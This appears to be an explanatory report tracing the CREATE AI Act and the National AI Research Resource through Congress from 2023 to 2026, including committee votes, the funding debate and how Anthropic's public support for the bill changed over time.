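Committees have approved versions of the CREATE AI Act three times, but neither the House nor the Senate has held a floor vote on it. Each version had sponsors from both parties. Anthropic publicly backed the first pair of bills but has said much less about the second.

| Bill | Introduced | Committee approval | Anthropic's public position |
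|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2714 (Senate) | July 27, 2023 | July 31, 2024 | Endorsed it and signed a letter for its passage |
| H.R. 5077 (House) | July 28, 2023 | September 11, 2024 | Endorsed it and signed a letter for its passage |
| H.R. 2385 (House) | March 26, 2025 | June 25, 2026 | Not on the published lists of supporters |
| S. 4441 (Senate) | April 29, 2026 | None known | Not on the published lists of supporters |

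### The first bills, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's first public support for the bill came when the senators introduced it and Senator Cory Booker's office named the company as one of eight supporters. This took little effort, as Anthropic did not supply a statement for the release. Microsoft, the director of NSF, former members of the National Security Commission on AI and a small company, NewMexico.AI, all did. The former commissioners asked Congress to "fully authorize and fund" the NAIRR.

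The bill then spent a year in committee, during which Jack Clark told the House Science Committee that Anthropic had endorsed it. LegiScan's *US HB5077* (2023), a record from a legislation tracker, shows that the Senate commerce committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, with a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* mistakenly dates this vote to 2025. The House Science Committee approved its own amended version by voice vote on September 11, 2024, according to LegiScan's *US SB2714* (2024).

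By then the House bill had 69 sponsors. But committee approval only makes a bill ready for a vote by the full chamber. Both committees had changed the text, so the House and Senate would also have had to agree on a single version, and they had less than four months left.

### The letter of November 18, 2024

Anthropic joined 77 other organizations in a letter to the four party leaders in Congress, asking them to pass the bill and provide "the necessary funding before the end of this year." The signatories were 27 companies and nonprofits, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and 51 universities and university systems.

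Anthropic was now asking named people to act by a deadline, which went well beyond letting a senator's office list it as a supporter. It was also asking for money. The signatories called passing the bill "just one step in fully establishing the NAIRR" and wanted "robust and reliable federal investment" to follow.

They did not say how much. Senator Heinrich had put $30 million for the NAIRR into the Senate's spending bill for fiscal year 2025, according to his office's release *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That was about 7 percent of what the task force wanted to spend each year, and a signatory could have considered it a good start or far too little. Congress never enacted that bill, and in March 2025 it passed a stopgap law to fund agencies for the rest of the fiscal year.

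The letter's main argument was about national competition. The signatories quoted the task force's warning that China's long-term investments threatened American dominance, and pointed out that more than 30 countries had announced AI strategies. They also argued that wider access to computing would bring more perspectives into research, train workers and speed up work on drugs, weather prediction and chip design.

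The letter left out Clark's more distinctive arguments. The signatories did not ask for computing on the scale of industry's or for outsiders to check what AI companies build, and they mentioned safety only in general terms. That is normal for a letter that had to be acceptable to 78 signatories, including Palantir and Portland State University. The letter is good evidence that Anthropic wanted Congress to pass and fund the bill, but weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted the NAIRR to do.

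Many of the signatories stood to gain. The universities' researchers would have used the NAIRR, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the kind of cloud computing it might have bought. Two of the pilot's donors, OpenAI and Nvidia, did not sign, although OpenAI had endorsed the House bill.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, organized a separate letter that Anthropic did not sign. It went only to the two House leaders and urged them to pass the bill before that Congress ended. Its 14 signatories were mostly trade associations, professional societies and policy groups, such as IEEE-USA and the Federation of American Scientists. No large AI developer signed it individually, so Anthropic's absence is not evidence of weaker support for the bill.

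### Why the first bills lapsed

The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, less than seven weeks after Anthropic signed the letter, and its unpassed bills expired. Congressional leaders gave no clear public reason for leaving out the CREATE AI Act. The best explanation is that it was a small bill, and Congress ran out of time without attaching it to a larger one.

Several other bills had the same problem. The House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills on the same day in September 2024. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) includes five of them. Three were back before the committee in 2026 under the same or similar names: one on AI literacy in schools, one on NSF's AI education programs, and one on training people to build trustworthy AI. If members had objected to something specific to the CREATE AI Act, the education bills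 should have done better.

Small bills often stall even when few people object to them. The Senate has little floor time, so it usually passes them by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Attaching a small bill to one that Congress has to pass avoids this problem. Congress had created the NAIRR task force that way, through a defense authorization bill. In 2025, CRA, the computing researchers' association, concluded that the CREATE AI Act still had bipartisan support but still needed to be attached to a larger package.

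The 2024 election may also have hurt the bill's chances. Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers of Congress, so their leaders could expect more control over any AI law if they waited until January.

### Funding by donation

Representative Anna Eshoo, who had led the first House bill, retired at the end of that Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of her original co-sponsors, introduced the new version with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists 35 sponsors, about half as many as the earlier House bill had. Of the 35, 26 are Democrats.

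The main change lets the NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. According to CRA, the sponsors expect partners to donate cloud computing, data, storage, models and teaching tools, so that the NAIRR can work "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure."

MeriTalk described this as funding the NAIRR from donations instead of new appropriations. That is a fair summary of the sponsors' plan, but Congress could still appropriate money too. The legal change is also smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 bill already required NSF to set up a process for accepting in-kind contributions. Those contributions were a supplement in the 2023 bill, and the sponsors now plan to make donations the main source of funding.

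Outside partners' gifts to the pilot were worth about $80 million. If that covered the two years originally planned for the pilot, it came to $40 million a year. The task force wanted $375 million a year for computing and other resources, so donors would have to give about nine times as much, and keep giving, to replace the public money.

Donations from other federal agencies are not free either. Taxpayers have already paid for the Department of Energy's supercomputers, and if the department gives time on them to the NAIRR, other users lose that time. This can still be worthwhile if the NAIRR's users have better projects, but it doesn't increase the country's total computing capacity.

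CRA wants a NAIRR and had signed TechNet's 2024 letter asking the House to pass the bill. After the 2025 version appeared, CRA questioned whether maintaining the program without federal support was "prudent in this funding environment." I think this is the most serious criticism of the bill.

The new plan also fits poorly with Anthropic's own arguments. In the November letter, Anthropic asked for reliable federal investment, and Clark had told the House that access provided by companies was not enough. A company could reasonably support the 2025 bill as better than nothing, but the bill is a weaker version of what Anthropic had asked for.

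### The 2026 Senate bill and the House vote

The four senators who introduced the 2023 bill reintroduced it on April 29, 2026. Their release lists almost the same four goals and four kinds of resource as the 2023 release, including the aim of reaching groups underrepresented in science and engineering.

Some of the senators changed their arguments. In 2023 Todd Young said that the NAIRR would "democratize AI safety research." In 2026 he warned against ceding leadership in AI to China, though he still mentioned safety. Mike Rounds reused an earlier statement but added a sentence saying that the bill would help achieve the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan. This made political sense, since the bill now needed Trump's signature.

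On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve an amended substitute for H.R. 2385. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte wanted advanced research to continue in universities as well, and worried that as computing needs grew, it "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies." Anthropic made a similar argument in 2022.

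The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, emphasized business more. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists access for small businesses and stronger partnerships between government and industry among the bill's highlights.

The unanimous vote is encouraging, but the committee had also approved the previous bill without trouble. The House bill did reach this point about two and a half months earlier in the election year than its predecessor. The Senate bill was further behind. In mid-June, AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on it since its introduction, whereas the 2023 version was about to get its committee vote at that point in the election year.

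### Cost and opposition

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, does not appear to have published an estimate for any version of the CREATE AI Act. An estimate might not have helped much, because CBO often left out spending that would depend on later appropriations. It did so for five of the six other bills in its December 2024 summary, all of which the House committee approved on the same day as H.R. 5077. The task force's figure of $2.6 billion over six years is therefore still the most useful one, though it is the cost of the task force's plan, not the bill.

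CRA blamed the lack of an authorized sum in H.R. 2385 on the budget climate of early 2025. By June 2026 that was a poor excuse, because the committee was clearly willing to authorize a large sum in an AI bill. On the day it approved the CREATE AI Act, it also approved H.R. 5351, an AI education bill that would authorize about $1.1 billion a year for NSF from 2027 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office. That is well over twice what the task force wanted for the NAIRR, though Congress might never provide the money.

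Members also argued about a much smaller sum in another of Obernolte's bills, which would write into law the federal center that tests AI systems for security risks and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the amount later. Roll Call reported no similar discussion of the NAIRR's budget.

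No committee member voted against the CREATE AI Act in 2026. Two Republicans each opposed a different bill at the same meeting, which suggests that members were willing to dissent when they disliked a bill. The more substantial objections have come from people outside Congress who think the NAIRR would subsidize large technology companies or would have too little money to work. A member worried about funding might still vote for the bill and hope to find the money later.

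### The search for a larger bill

Obernolte has tried to include the NAIRR in two packages. He and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the first, the American Leadership in AI Act, in April 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill would expand access to shared research resources. The bill went to seven House committees, which is a drawback of large packages, and LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026) shows no action after that.

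The second, more ambitious and much more controversial, is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Roll Call reported that it would make the NAIRR and the testing center permanent and add safety rules for frontier models. It would also override many state AI laws, for three years according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

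The limit on state AI laws could easily block the NAIRR, because many people object to overriding state laws, while hardly anyone in Congress objects to giving researchers more computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Anthropic might well judge a three-year limit paired with federal safety rules differently, but its support for the CREATE AI Act cannot count as support for a package that includes such a limit.

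Parts of the draft have since gone ahead separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that House members introduced a stand-alone bill in July to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. By September, much of the pressure on Congress was for safeguards of this kind. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick route to a law.

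This could help the NAIRR if Congress passes an AI law broad enough to include popular research programs. It could also make the NAIRR a lower priority for lawmakers, because a shared computing resource does little about the immediate risks that worry them.

As of early December 2026, the House committee's June vote appears to be the last formal action on either bill. Both will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes one or includes its contents in another law. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had hoped for a House vote before then, according to her office. The bill is in much the same position as when Anthropic signed the November 2024 letter, with committee support, no floor vote and about a month left.

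### Whether Anthropic still supports the bill

Anthropic is not on either of the main lists of supporters for the current bills. Senator Heinrich's office named six organizations in April 2026: the AI Policy Network, the Information Technology Industry Council, Cognizant, SeedAI, the Business Software Alliance and Indiana University. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three: IEEE-USA, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council.

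These lists are poor evidence that Anthropic changed its mind. Of the 78 organizations that signed the November 2024 letter, only Indiana University appears on either list, and the other 77 are very unlikely to have all stopped supporting the bill. Google, Microsoft and IBM are missing too. The lists also omit at least one current supporter. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, endorsed the bill when it was introduced in this Congress.

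The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) also leaves Anthropic off its list of the first bill's endorsers, which includes OpenAI, Google and IBM, although Clark told the same committee that the company had endorsed the bill.

Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House focused on testing models for national security risks, export controls, security at AI labs, energy, government use of AI and economic effects. In its July 2025 response to the finished AI Action Plan, the company welcomed the continuation of the NAIRR pilot and said it had long supported the NAIRR. It was still listed as a provider to the pilot in January 2026.

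Anthropic probably still favors a permanent NAIRR. But the July 2025 statement praised the resource and the pilot without asking Congress to pass H.R. 2385, which had been introduced four months earlier. The November 2024 letter remains Anthropic's clearest public request for a law and the money to carry it out.
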